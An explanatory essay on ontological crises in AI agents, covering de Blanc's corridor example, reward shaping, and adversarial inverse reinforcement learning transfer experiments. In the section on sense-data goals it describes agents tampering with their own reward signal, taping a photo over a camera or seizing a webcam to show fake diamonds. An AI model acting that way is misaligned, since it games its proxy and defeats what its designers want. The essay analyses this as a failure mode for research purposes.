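# What small-scale reward transfer experiments show about ontological crises

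## What is an ontological crisis, and which small experiments are said to bear on it?

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal is defined in terms of one model of the world and it comes to believe a different model. The new model may leave out the things the goal was about, or divide them into different categories. The goal then has no settled meaning, and the agent has no way to rank the outcomes it now foresees. Most writing on the subject concerns artificial agents. Several small machine-learning experiments appear to reproduce the problem on a small scale, but researchers disagree about whether they do. Much of that disagreement is about what counts as a change of model.

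Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, illustrated the problem with an agent that knows only classical physics. Its job is to keep a region of space at a set temperature. In classical physics temperature is a matter of how atoms move, so the goal comes down to a rule about atoms: feed in their motion, get out a number that measures how good the situation is. Then the agent adopts quantum physics. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum description, and the new model may not mention them at all. The agent now predicts the world better than before, but it cannot work out whether the region is at the right temperature, because the rule asks for inputs that the model no longer produces. (A physicist would reply that quantum mechanics has its own account of temperature. It does, but somebody had to work that account out, and the agent's goal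 did not contain it.)

"Ontology" here means the way a particular system represents reality. This is the computer-science usage, which *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) distinguishes from the philosophical one, the study of what exists. Designers could in principle fix that representation permanently, but de Blanc thinks an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. According to *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that Eliezer Yudkowsky started, an agent would probably run into the problem long before any revolution in physics, when it found a more efficient way to represent the thing it was supposed to produce.

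### A crate in a room of nine squares

The experiments come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. We can introduce the vocabulary with a toy example, in which a robot is in a room laid out as a three-by-three grid of squares, with one crate it can push.

A state is one complete way the world can be. In this room, a state consists of the robot's square and the crate's square, and since the two cannot share a square, there are 9 × 8 = 72 states. The robot has four actions: step north, south, east or west. If it steps into the crate, the crate slides one square further on, provided there is room. The dynamics are the rule that determines which state follows each state and action. The reward function assigns a number to what happens. Suppose it gives 1 in the eight states where the crate is in the north-east corner and 0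 in the rest. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. If the crate starts in the middle of the room, one good policy is for the robot to push it east, walk round to its south side and push it north.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard formal version, a Markov decision process M = (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The reward function R takes a state, an action and the resulting state and returns a number. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and p gives the probability of each starting state. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Often the agent does not see the state directly but receives an observation, such as a camera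 image, which a further function determines from the state.

All of this describes the room itself, but the robot may also have a world model, its own version of S and T, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. The ontology is the set of things that model represents, here nine squares, one robot and one crate.

Suppose the robot now concludes that there is no crate, only twenty loose bricks that have always happened to move together. The reward function takes the crate's square as input, but a state in the new model lists only a square for each brick. In de Blanc's notation, the utility function is a map U: O₀ → ℝ from states of the old ontology O₀ to real numbers, and the agent is trying to apply it to a state of the new ontology O₁. Wei Dai (2012) describes a similar robot in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. It collects spare change around a house until a prankster upgrades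 its world model to particle physics. Its utility function then throws a domain error, and the robot crashes.

Crashing is the simplest outcome, but a more capable robot would patch the rule. It could give a reward of 1 only if all twenty bricks are in the corner, a reward of 1 if most of them are, or a twentieth for each brick there. These three rules give the same reward in every situation the robot has met, but different rewards for a pile with twelve bricks in the corner and eight in the next square. The old reward function provides no basis for choosing between them.

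### The way out through sense data

An obvious way to protect a goal from an ontological crisis is to define it over what the agent perceives. The robot's camera delivers images in the same format whatever the robot comes to believe about bricks, so a reward function that scores images for showing a crate in the corner never needs translating. De Blanc notes that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, works this way. It tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel, and no discovery about physics can make those numbers meaningless.

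de Blanc rejects this escape because it protects the wrong thing. The people who build an agent care about what it does to the world outside it. The image is a proxy for the crate, and an agent that wants the image may find it easier to tape a photograph over the lens. de Blanc would rather put the external facts directly into the utility function than leave them in a separate signalling system that the agent has a motive to manipulate. Arbital has the same objection in a version about diamonds: ask for webcam pictures of diamonds, and the agent builds a device that seizes the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

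A critical comment under the Arbital entry argues that perceptions can do more than supply a reward. An agent could learn from perception what a word such as "programmer" refers to, and the same learning mechanism could find the referent again under a new physical theory. The commenter therefore sees the crisis as largely an artefact of examples in which somebody writes the goal by hand into a hard-coded model, but grants that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem. The proposal seems reasonable, but the learning mechanism would still have to identify the right thing in an ontology that its designers have never seen. In the bricks example, it would have to decide how to treat the pile that is twelve parts in the corner.

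Refusing to change the ontology does not help much either. Arbital describes an agent that wants as much diamond as possible and can only consider universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining hypothesis is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer, so its goal keeps its original meaning but no longer applies to our world.

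### Dynamics, observations, states

Much of the confusion about the experiments comes from using "the world changed" for quite different events. The crate room can keep them apart.

Suppose somebody puts up a partition between the middle square and the square east of it. This changes the dynamics. The robot's old policy now pushes the crate into the partition, so the robot needs a new route, north first and then east. But all 72 states still exist and the same eight still give a reward of 1, so the reward function is still defined for everything that can happen.

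Suppose instead that somebody paints the crate blue. This changes the robot's observations but, again, not its reward function. The robot may fail to recognise the crate, or mistake it for a shadow, and behave absurdly as a result. Its error is a factual one about which state it is in.

In the bricks example, the set of states in the robot's model changes, although the room itself does not. The robot's goal was a rule over the old set of states, and losing that set is an ontological crisis in the strict sense. When the robot meets a partition or a coat of paint, its goal can still be well defined.

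"State variation" and "reward variation", as the technical literature uses the terms, do not describe an ontological crisis. Kirk and colleagues sorted 55 test environments by what varies between training and testing, and found state variation in 42, observation variation in 29, reward variation in 20 and dynamics variation in 19. By state variation they mean that the agent starts from different arrangements, for example with a crate in a square where it never began during training. Their formalism gives all variants of an environment the same underlying set of states and actions, so it has no natural way to represent a new vocabulary for describing the world. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "task generalisation" when only the reward function differs at test time, and "dynamics generalisation" when only the dynamics differ. In task generalisation the experimenter supplies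 a new goal already defined over states that have an agreed description, which an agent in an ontological crisis does not get.

Popular usage is looser. LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* applies the term whenever an agent's model of reality changes, and gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human case. Wei Dai doubts that this is a crisis, or at least a severe one, because removing the gods from a world of gods, oneself, other people and dumb matter changes little compared with moving to a world of microscopic particles. Pärnpuu uses the term for several separate problems and distinguishes changes of granularity, as when subatomic particles replace atoms, from changes of context, in which the level of detail stays the same but a category needs re-evaluating (a pointing finger is harmless in one culture and an insult in another). The choice of definition affects which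 experiments are relevant. If any revision of a model counts, then a robot that discovers a partition has had an ontological crisis, and almost every experiment on changed environments is relevant by definition. Under the strict definition, an experiment's relevance has to be argued for.

### Three families of experiment

In the first family, a researcher writes down two small models, puts a utility function on one and computes a translation to the other. De Blanc's example is a corridor that the agent believed had four places but turns out to have five. This is a crisis in the strict sense, because the set of states changes while the agent's sensors and motors stay fixed. It is a mild one, though, because the extra place is the same sort of thing as the other four, and one could raise Wei Dai's complaint about the gods against this example.

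The next group of experiments reuses a learned reward. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. They then used that reward to train a new policy in an altered environment, such as a maze with its walls moved or a simulated four-legged walker with two legs disabled. These alterations, like the partition in the crate room, change the dynamics, meaning how states follow from actions. This was deliberate, since their analysis concerns pairs of environments that share a reward and differ only in dynamics.

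Finally, training can be underspecified, meaning that the training data fit several goals that lead to different behaviour later. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a video game called CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved the coin to see whether the agents would go to it or to the right-hand end. They describe the general setting as a shift in observations or in dynamics. The meanings of state, action and reward do not change, since the coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0, wherever the coin is. In the crate room, the equivalent would be to keep the crate beside a red lamp throughout training and then move the lamp.

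So the experiments with trained agents keep the set of states fixed, and the only experiment that changes it is a calculation about two hand-written models.

Some researchers think this matters less than it seems to, because they see the same failure in all these cases. An agent forms a rule from limited experience, then extrapolates badly when the regularities behind the rule no longer hold. For roughly this reason, Stuart Armstrong has suggested that ontological crises and misbehaviour outside the training environment are the same problem. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman use "model splintering" for cases where features and concepts that are valid in one world model break down in another. The term fits CoinRun fairly well from the agent's side, since "coin" and "far right" were effectively one feature until the test separated them. (A commenter on their definitions asked how splintering would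 then differ from ordinary underspecification.) Other researchers think the resemblance hides the hard part. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on why fixed values may fail AI systems, argues that retraining can in principle correct an ordinary shift in the data, which is a statistical matter, but does not repair a conceptual change, because the new preference data still use the old concepts. A few training levels with the coin somewhere else would show the CoinRun agent which goal its trainers meant. It is much less clear what data would show the temperature agent how to score a quantum state, unless somebody had already done the translation. If the old goal and the agent's knowledge of physics are enough to determine that translation, the crisis is a difficult case of extrapolation, and the small experiments at least test the right kind of problem. If they are not enough, the agent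 has to make a choice that none of the trained agents in these experiments faced.

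## What happens in the first worked example, a corridor that turns out to be longer than believed?

In de Blanc's very simple worked example of an ontological crisis, an agent believes that it lives in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it was. Its sensor distinguishes the right-hand end from the middle cells, which all look alike. The agent wants to stand at the right-hand end, so its utility function assigns the four cells the values (0, 0, 0, 1). It then comes to believe that the corridor has five cells, but its utility function has only four values.

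Most people would intuitively send the agent to the new right-hand end. De Blanc wants a procedure that calculates this answer without being given the correspondence between old and new cells.

### Two corridors written as matrices

Each model is a finite set of states with a transition matrix T for every action and a single output matrix A. A column of T stands for the state the agent is in now, and the numbers in it are the probabilities of each next state. In the four-cell corridor, the matrix for "step right" is:

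| | from cell 1 | from cell 2 | from cell 3 | from cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to cell 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to cell 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows the effect of the wall, where a step right from cell 4 ends in cell 4. The output matrix A works the same way, with a row for each signal the sensor can give. T₀ and A₀ belong to the old model, and T₁ and A₁ to the new one. The two models have different states but share the same actions and sensor signals, which the method uses to connect them.

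The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. It runs backwards because the utility function U accepts only old states, so the agent has to turn a new state into an old one before it can score it. The map is stochastic, meaning that it may assign a new cell to several old cells with different probabilities. The translated utility is U composed with φ:

U′(s) = Σₒ U(o) φ(o | s)

The utility of a new cell s is therefore the average of the old cells' utilities, weighted by how strongly φ maps s to each old cell o. This is simple arithmetic once φ is known, so the only hard part is finding φ.

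De Blanc wants φ to have three properties. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that one is a relabelling of the other, φ should be that relabelling. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly an isomorphism.

The third desideratum matters most here because the two corridors have no exact match. Crossing the old one takes three steps, and crossing the new one takes four. The same difficulty arises with bisimulation, a standard notion in computer science of when two states are equivalent. Roughly, two states are bisimilar if every transition from one can be matched by a transition from the other, and the resulting states are also bisimilar. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) calls this too stringent for practical use. In its example, two states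 each have some probability of leading to the only state that pays a reward. Any difference between those probabilities, however small, means the states are not bisimilar. We therefore need a measure of how far two states, or two models, are from matching.

### Scoring a candidate translation

De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a probability distribution p with a second distribution q that is meant to approximate it:

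D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, explains the divergence through likelihood. Say p describes how a die really falls and q is a model of the die. Over many rolls, we take the geometric mean of the probabilities q gave to the results. The divergence is the negative logarithm of that mean, corrected for the die's own unpredictability. It is zero if the distributions match and infinite if q gives zero probability to a result that can happen.

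Nothing in the corridor is random. Every column of T and A contains a single 1, so the divergence reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the approximation gives to the one true outcome. The divergence is 0 bits if that probability is 1, 1 bit if it is one half, 2 bits if it is a quarter, and infinite if it is zero.

The approximations come from taking a detour through the other model. For this de Blanc needs a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. It cannot be a true inverse, since five cells do not fit one-to-one into four, but it should come close. Start in an old cell, use φ⁻¹ to move to the new model, take a step right there, and use φ to come back. If the translation is good, the agent ends up where a step right in the old model would have taken it. The same test runs in the other direction, starting from a new cell. The sensor supplies two more comparisons: A₀φ,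 the signal that the old model predicts for a translated new cell, should match A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should match A₀. (In the printed formula the dimensions of these output terms do not match, so the version here follows the paper's prose.) Adding everything up over the actions x gives the quantity to minimise:

Σₓ [ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The divergence between two matrices here is the sum of the divergences between their columns. The utility function appears nowhere in the expression.

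### The published answer

De Blanc searched for the two maps by hill climbing: start from a random guess, make small changes, and keep those that lower the sum. Hill climbing can get stuck at a point that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result. This is the φ that came out:

| | new cell 1 | new cell 2 | new cell 3 | new cell 4 | new cell 5 |
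|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.504 | 0 | 0 |
| old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends go to the ends, and the cells next to them go to the cells next to them. The new middle cell has no counterpart, and φ counts it as about half the old second cell and half the old third. (The corridor's moves are mirror images of each other, so the small departure from one half is probably left over from the search.)

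Following one detour shows where the half comes from. In the new corridor, a step right from cell 3 leads to cell 4. If the agent takes the same step through the old model, it starts in old cell 2 with probability 0.504 and steps to old cell 3, or starts in old cell 3 with probability 0.496 and steps to old cell 4. It then has to translate back using φ⁻¹. Given this φ, the sum is smallest when φ⁻¹ sends old cell 3 to new cell 4 with a probability of about 0.71 and to the new middle cell otherwise, and always sends old cell 4 to new cell 5. The detour therefore reaches the correct cell with probability 0.504 × 0.71, or about 0.36, which gives a penalty of roughly 1.5 bits.

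If φ had mapped the middle cell entirely to old cell 3, the detour would always have overshot to the right-hand end. The correct outcome would then have had probability zero, making the penalty infinite. This is avoidable only if φ⁻¹ sometimes translates the old right-hand end into a middle cell, but then the sensor terms add their own penalty.

This makes the blend look partly like a product of the chosen measure, since the divergence penalizes an error of one cell as heavily as an error of four. Ferns and colleagues base their own measure on the Kantorovich metric, which compares two distributions by the least work needed to turn one into the other, where moving probability takes more work the more the states differ. Under a measure like that, overshooting by one cell would carry a finite penalty, and a φ that puts the middle cell wholly on one side might have scored better than the blend.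 De Blanc does not argue that the divergence is the correct choice, and describes the whole method as ad hoc.

None of this matters for the agent's actual goal. Multiplying (0, 0, 0, 1) by φ gives the translated utility (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent goes to the new right-hand end, as most people would have told it to.

### Standing in the third cell

If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, a case the paper leaves out, its utility function would be (0, 0, 1, 0). The same φ would turn this into (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so the agent would value the fourth cell of the new corridor about twice as much as the third.

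"Two steps from the left-hand end" and "one step from the right-hand end" describe the same cell in the old corridor, but cells 3 and 4 in the new one. The old goal therefore gives no reason to prefer either description. The translation favours the second by about two to one because the new fourth cell, like the old third cell, is next to an end cell, and the new third cell is not.

The agent's behaviour also changes. If it can only move left or right, it cannot stay in a middle cell, so in the old corridor it would step back and forth between cell 3 and either neighbour, with no preference between them. Under the translated utility, stepping between cells 3 and 4 earns an average of 0.748 per step and stepping between cells 4 and 5 earns 0.5, so the agent now prefers one side.

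The right-hand end avoids this because it is easy to identify. The sensor responds to it, and the dynamics also set it apart, since an agent that keeps stepping right will get there and stay there. A middle cell can be identified only by its position relative to other things, which changed when the corridor grew. Transferring a goal that has no distinctive observation therefore depends much more on details of the method, such as how the measure treats near misses.

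In an extreme version, the old model contains a real diamond and a fake that the agent can never tell apart, whatever it does or senses. The new model also contains a pair like this. A φ that matches real with real gets exactly the same score as a φ that swaps them, so the search picks one by chance. De Blanc wanted utility functions that refer to external facts rather than sense data. But this method identifies those facts through the agent's sensors and actions, so it can't identify a fact that never affects either.

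### What the goal was for

Whether the method's answer for the right-hand end is correct depends on why the designer wanted the agent there. Suppose two people build the same agent for different reasons. One wants it by a window in the right-hand end wall, and the other wants it under a lamp three steps from the left-hand end. Both believe the corridor has four cells, so they write the utility function (0, 0, 0, 1), and their model includes neither the window nor the lamp. When the corridor turns out to have five cells, the first person wants the agent in cell 5 and the second wants it in cell 4. The method sends it to cell 5 in both cases and gives cell 4 a utility of zero.

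Improving the search would not fix this, because the method receives identical inputs in both cases. "Cleanly" can only mean that φ assigns the old right-hand end to a single new cell rather than spreading it over several. Whether that is the intended cell depends on the purpose of the goal, which the method does not take into account.

The fault seems to lie in the model. If the lamp gave a distinctive sensor reading in both corridors, the output terms would identify the lit cell and the translation would follow it. A realistic world model would also have far more landmarks than this corridor, so fewer goals would be as vulnerable as the third cell. But a landmark helps only if the designers, or the agent's own learning, put it into the old model before the change.

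### How far structure alone can go

The example shows that a translation can be computed from structure alone. The procedure lined up the two corridors as a person would, without being given a list of matching cells. In this case, then, the problem was defined well enough to calculate an answer, which one might have doubted beforehand. The result holds for two small, handwritten models that share their sensors and actions.

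De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc and intractable for large models, and that hill climbing may stop at a local optimum. The corridor requires two maps of twenty numbers each. The crate room has 72 states. If its new model lists a square for each of twenty bricks, and any brick can be in any square except the robot's, that model has about 10¹⁹ states, and φ alone would need more than 10²⁰ entries.

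A neural network can avoid writing out the whole table, and there is now good evidence that translation from structure works at a much larger scale in at least one setting. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to translate between embeddings, the long lists of numbers that language software uses to represent the meaning of a text. Different models produce incompatible embeddings of the same text. The team trained a translator between pairs of models on two sets of a million passages with no passage in common, so its training data contained no matched pairs. Part of the training resembles de Blanc's detours, since it requires an embedding translated into the other model's space and back to end up where it started. Other parts require translations to preserve the distances between texts and to resemble the target model's real embeddings.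 The training was unstable, so the researchers, like de Blanc, kept the best of several runs.

On new text from the same source, the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates at least 82 per cent of the time for every pair of models in the main comparison, and over 90 per cent of the time for most. Accuracy was lower on medical records. For one pair it fell from 84 per cent to 1 per cent, although the average similarity between a translation and its target fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The translations were still in the right region but were not precise enough to distinguish one patient's record from another's. This resembles the corridor, where φ keeps the overall layout but blurs the middle. Translation is also easier here because both models represent the same sort of text and had similar training. An agent that replaces atoms with quantum states in its model of the world has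 no such assurance that its old and new models represent the same things.

Theory has moved on as well. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define a distance between a state s in one model and a state s′ in another:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ W(s, s′, a) }

The first term is the difference in reward for action a. W is the earth mover's distance between the two distributions over next states, measured with d itself, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. From this they prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by carrying a policy from one model to the other, given a map between the states. De Blanc's sum has no such guarantee. They tested the limit on randomly generated models with 20 states and 5 actions, and it held in every trial they plotted, where an earlier measure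 had failed.

But the definition needs R₂, a reward function for the new model, which an agent in an ontological crisis does not have. Without the reward terms, all five cells of the new corridor would be at distance zero from all four cells of the old one, because the calculation starts every distance at zero and only differences in reward increase it. Differences in sensor signals could replace the reward terms, which would at least separate the ends from the middle. The guarantee would then cover only goals that depend on what the agent senses, and de Blanc had already rejected such goals.

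## Does a reward learned in one environment still work when the environment changes?

De Blanc's agent started with a utility function that somebody had written down, but a learner that watches an expert must first infer one. The expert's behaviour fits many different rewards, and some of them work only in the environment where the expert was acting. This causes difficulty in the tests by Fu and colleagues, where only the dynamics change.

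### Many rewards for one behaviour

People can do the same thing for different reasons, so an observer cannot always infer the reason from the act. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat this as a basic limit on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything an expert does, because it makes every policy equally good.

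Researchers usually rule out the zero reward by assuming that the expert is slightly random. It takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones, and the proportions reveal how much better one action is than another. That still leaves a large family of rewards that no amount of data can separate. An important part of this family comes from potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It turns a reward r into a new reward r′:

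r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state.

Shaping changes the individual rewards but not the choice of policy. The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it enters s′ and gives up Φ(s′) when it leaves. Because it leaves one step later, it discounts that loss by γ, and the two amounts cancel. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

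[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends and bounded elsewhere, the total depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's score from that state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best.

### Swapping left and right

Suppose an agent starts at a fork, A. Left leads to B, and right leads to a dead end, where the episode ends with no reward. Continuing from B gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. An observer watches an expert and learns a reward that includes shaping, with a potential Φ of 10 at B and zero everywhere else.

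| | true reward | learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| at A, go left | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| at A, go right | 0 | 0 |
| at B, go on | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 |

The learned reward values are very different from the true ones, but they lead to the same returns. Going left earns 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 and going right earns 0, as under the true reward. If the expert follows the standard model of slight randomness, with a weight of 1 on being random, it goes left about 71 per cent of the time under either reward, so watching it for longer would not show which reward it has.

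If the two exits are swapped, left leads to the dead end and right leads to B. Under the true reward, right has a return of 0.9 and left has a return of 0. Under the learned reward, left still gives a reward of 9 and the episode then ends, while right has a return of 0 + 0.9 × (−9) = −8.1. An agent that trains on the learned reward will go to the dead end.

The shaping formula would still have worked after the swap if the learner had stored the potential and applied the formula to whatever state actually came next. It would have given 0 for left and 9 for right, and the agent would have gone right. The agent failed because the learned reward assigned the 9 to the action "left" instead of to arriving at B. A reward that takes only states and actions as input can't separate the two, because going left always led to B in the training environment.

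Fu and colleagues therefore proposed learning a reward that depends on the state alone. Such a reward gives A the same number whichever way the agent turns, so it cannot record 9 for one exit and 0 for the other. Their theorem requires that the true reward also depend only on the state and that chains of links join all the states. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. Under these conditions, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, which makes no difference in a task that never ends, and it gives the right policy under any dynamics. The proof works when each action has one definite result, but a later example will show a problem when results depend on chance.

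### The maze and the ant

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, is the method that Fu and colleagues built on this idea. It trains two things in alternation. A policy tries to behave like the expert, and a classifier called the discriminator estimates whether a given step came from the expert or from the policy:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s))

Training raises f on steps that the expert takes more often than the policy does. The policy then trains on f, plus a bonus for staying random, and moves closer to the expert. Once the two match, the discriminator can do no better than chance on any step.

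At that point f may mostly record which actions the expert tends to take, which would be useless after a swap like the one at the fork. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The h terms have the same form as potential shaping, so they can account for the shaping, and the learner uses g in the new environment.

The first test used randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where taking any action from one particular state gave a reward of 1. When the reward term g depended only on the state, the method recovered the true reward up to a constant, and an agent trained on it performed optimally under new, randomly drawn dynamics. When g could also depend on the action, the method learned a shaped reward, and an agent trained on it did only slightly better than one acting at random.

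The larger tests were the maze and the four-legged walker, or "ant". In the maze, a point had to reach a target by going round a wall, on the left in training and on the right at test time. The ant had learned to run forwards, and without the use of its two front legs it needed a new gait. In both cases the researchers trained the expert on a known reward and hid that reward from the learner, which gave them a ground truth for scoring the result. Two pages of the benchmark tracker Wizwand, *Transfer Learning on Point Mass-Maze shifting (test)* and *Transfer Learning on Ant Disabled Morphology (test)*, list the mean scores, where higher is better:

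| What guided the agent in the new environment | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| older adversarial method, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| older adversarial method, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| policy copied from the expert, no retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

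In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. The state-action reward encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked, and did slightly worse than reusing the copied policy.

The ant result is less clear-cut. Fu and colleagues describe the behaviour in their transfer tests as optimal or near-optimal, but the ant's score of 130.3 is only about 41 per cent of the score achieved with the true reward. Even so, the disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the best gait for the intact ant is to run sideways. No demonstration could have shown it how to crawl, so a learned reward can lead to suitable behaviour that the expert never displayed.

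The state-only restriction was not enough by itself, since the older method failed with it too. That method also did badly on most tasks that involved no transfer, so its failure here may have little to do with the change of environment. The restriction also lowered AIRL's score when Fu and colleagues tested a simulated half-cheetah in its original environment, from 1,839.8 with a state-action reward to 891.9 with a state-only one. A state-only reward cannot represent a goal that is partly about the actions themselves, such as saving effort.

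### What happened in later tests

These experiments date from 2017. In 2018, *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Qureshi, Boots and Yip, dropped the state-only restriction. It let the reward depend on both state and action but tied the potential to "empowerment", a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. The paper reported successful transfer to altered environments.

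Rewards learned with AIRL did not always transfer. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, learned rewards for four simulated robots and then varied gravity between about half and nearly twice its normal strength. As well as final scores, they measured how often the learned and true rewards agreed, at each step of retraining, on whether the policy had just improved. For state-only AIRL, the two agreed between 29 and 61 per cent of the time, depending on the robot, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

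They attribute part of this to a cause unrelated to dynamics. By the end of training, the discriminator has been trained on mostly good imitations for a long time and can no longer recognise bad ones. In a half-cheetah test of a related method, the final discriminator gave more reward to poor behaviour than to good behaviour. An agent that starts from scratch in a new environment behaves poorly at first, so a reward like this misleads it from the beginning.

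Luo and colleagues' own method averages the discriminators saved throughout training. It also feeds them an encoding of states and actions that contains as little information as possible about the next state. Agreement with the true reward rose to 91 to 94 per cent. The limit on information needed careful tuning, because too strict a limit removed information that the reward depends on.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also blamed poor transfer on the training procedure. They kept AIRL but changed the algorithms that train the policy. They learned the reward using an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's experience, then switched in the new environment to one that also reuses old experience. The results came close to those from training with the true reward in all five of their transfers, including harder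 mazes and an ant with legs twice as long. Transfer was poor when they used the second type of algorithm to learn the reward.

More recent methods do better still on some tests. Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped* lists normalised transfer scores from May 2026 for a flipped version of the point maze, with 96 for a method called TRIRL and 6 for AIRL. AIRL almost matched the true reward in the original maze, so its result seems to depend heavily on the details of the maze and the implementation. Gui, Banerjee and Doshi (2026) train separate encoders for the dynamics and the goal, and report that their method transfers to new combinations of the two after a few examples.

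Failed transfer in one of these experiments is therefore weak evidence that the goal was ambiguous, because the training algorithm may have been unstable or the discriminator may have stopped detecting bad behaviour. Good transfer is also limited evidence that the goal was clear, since training may have found a transferable reward by luck when other rewards also fit. We need the theory to find out how much luck is involved.

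### How bad the ambiguity can get

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) considers rewards that may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Such a reward would have prevented the agent's failure at the fork if the learner had stored the right potential. But letting rewards depend on the next state also adds an ambiguity. A slightly random expert's behaviour depends only on the average reward of each action, so the learner can move reward among the possible next states as long as that average stays the same. Rewards for transitions that never happen in training can take any value.

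A learned reward can match the true reward on average in one environment but not after a small change in probabilities. If an action leads to one state 90 per cent of the time and to another 10 per cent of the time, and the true reward is 0 in both, then a learned reward of 10 for the first state and −90 for the second has the same average, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. If the probabilities shift to 89 and 11 per cent, the learned reward's average becomes −1. If the learned rewards were a hundred times larger, the same shift would change their average from 0 to −100.

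Skalse and colleagues proved the general case. For any true reward, any two sets of dynamics, and any list of values L(s, a), there is a reward that fits the expert's training behaviour perfectly but whose average in the new environment is exactly L(s, a) for every state and action where the dynamics differ. If the dynamics differ everywhere, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained.

Testing in the original environment would not reveal the problem, because a learned reward can rank every policy correctly there and still be useless elsewhere. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, this kind of redistribution, and multiplication by a positive number.

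The theorem proves that a bad reward exists, but a learner may not find it. When the dynamics change only slightly, the bad reward needs extreme values that nearly cancel, like the 10 and −90 above, and nothing in most learning algorithms favors such values. Redistribution is also impossible if the reward cannot depend on the next state, but potential shaping is still possible, and it was enough to cause the failure at the fork.

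### Watching more than one expert

An observer who could also watch an expert at the swapped fork would see the expert go right most of the time. The learned reward with 9 on "left" predicts the opposite, so the observer could rule that reward out. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such extra observations are enough to determine the reward.

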